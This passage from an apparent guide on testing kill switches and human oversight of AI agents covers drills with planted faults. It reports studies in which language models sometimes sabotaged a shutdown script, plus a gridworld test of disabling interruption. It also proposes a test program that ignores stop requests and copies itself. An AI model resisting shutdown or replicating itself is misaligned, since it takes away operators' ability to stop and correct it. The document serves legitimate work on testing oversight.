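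*Annual Break-Glass Testing*, an unsigned guidance page, describes a broader exercise in which staff try the stop button, the infrastructure kill switch and a software flag, check that alerts reach everyone on the list, and restart the system by the documented procedure. They fix and retest any fault before they count the exercise as complete. The exercise tests staff as well as controls, and it includes a restart, which a button test can easily leave out. But it takes place once a year, so a firm would need 30 years to collect 30 trials, and it is held in a planned maintenance window, when everyone is awake and expecting it.

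Records of human review don't fill the gap, because an inattentive reviewer still leaves approvals, timestamps and signatures. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a vendor's blog post, argues that human oversight "can stop working while producing exactly the same evidence as when it worked". Kovrr calls oversight the only control with this weakness, but the shop's scope filter has it too. Testing whether either one works requires planting a fault.

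### Unannounced drills with planted faults

On a night that the operator doesn't know about, a supervisor at the security firm could replace agent 6 with a script that works through a dummy server. At 03:20 the script's trace begins to show names from a fake customer table. The firm then records:

- the time from the first name on the screen to the operator's first response, such as opening the trace;
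- the time from that response to the command;
- which command the operator chose, since a pause would be too weak for a leak;
- how many more fake records the script read before it stopped;
- whether the operator missed the leak altogether.

Test results have to include operators who miss the leak. If nine operators stop the script within a minute and the tenth never notices the leak, averaging only the nine response times makes the group look far better than it is.

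The firm should never switch off a real protection to run a drill during a live engagement. To simulate a scope filter that has gone silent, it can hide the filter's signal on the operator's display while the filter keeps working. Someone who knows about the drill should watch throughout and be able to end it if a real problem begins. The client should agree in advance to a possible interruption. Operators also need a standing rule to treat every alarm as real, or they may start dismissing real ones as drills.

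Airports have run drills like this for years. X-ray software at many checkpoints occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, then displays a message that it was a test. This measures how often each screener finds the weapon. It also makes targets less rare, which should help screeners find them, judging by the luggage experiment. But that complicates the measurement, because an operator who gets a drill every week may do better than one who sees only a real incident once a year. A firm has to keep running the drills to keep any such improvement.

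Unannounced tests can give very different results from routine checks, and can show how badly a staffed and equipped system performs. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover investigators had carried banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those failures involved machines and procedures as well as people, so they don't measure only how attentive the staff were.

Drills give weak evidence about any one person. If an operator passes a drill every month for a year, the upper bound on their chance of missing the next one is still about 22%. If 20 operators each do 12 drills, the firm has 240 results but only 20 people, so the correction for clusters applies again. The firm can still learn a good deal about the display. If most operators take over a minute to notice the fake names, the problem is probably more with the screen than with the staff.

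### How agents respond to interruption

Researchers have also built tests of whether the agent itself accepts a stop. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds that DeepMind published in 2017, includes an early one. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and one square on the way interrupts it half the time. The agent fails the test if it detours to press a button that disables the interruption.

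In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether language models would interfere with being shut down. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer, then received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. The model had enough access to alter the shutdown script. Across more than 100,000 trials, several leading models of the time sometimes sabotaged the script, even when their instructions told them not to interfere. The worst combination of model and instructions led to sabotage in 97% of trials.

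Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, argued that an earlier version of the test gave the models conflicting orders to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. In their own runs, the sabotage disappeared once they told the models that shutdown took priority, which suggests that confusion explains much of the early result. The cause matters less to the shop than the model's access to the script.

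A redirect depends more on the model. Also in 2025, Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, interrupted reasoning models partway through maths and programming problems, and in some trials gave them new information. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. The models have changed since then, but the test design would suit the shop. A tester could remove a machine from the scope early, midway and late in an attack, and count the requests the agent still tries to send to it. The scope filter should block all of them, so its log would record both the model's mistakes and the blocked requests.

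These experiments measure what the model does, not how long the whole system takes to stop. Chen and colleagues survey other safety benchmarks for agents, which cover harmful actions, hidden instructions and exposure of private data.

A program with no model in it may be the best subject for testing an enforced stop. A tester could extend Hemingway's endlessly looping demonstration agent to ignore requests to end, start a copy of itself in the background and keep requesting numbered pages. The program behaves the same way in every trial and costs almost nothing to run. If the kill switch can't stop it within 5 seconds, the tester doesn't need a real agent that resists to show that the switch is inadequate.
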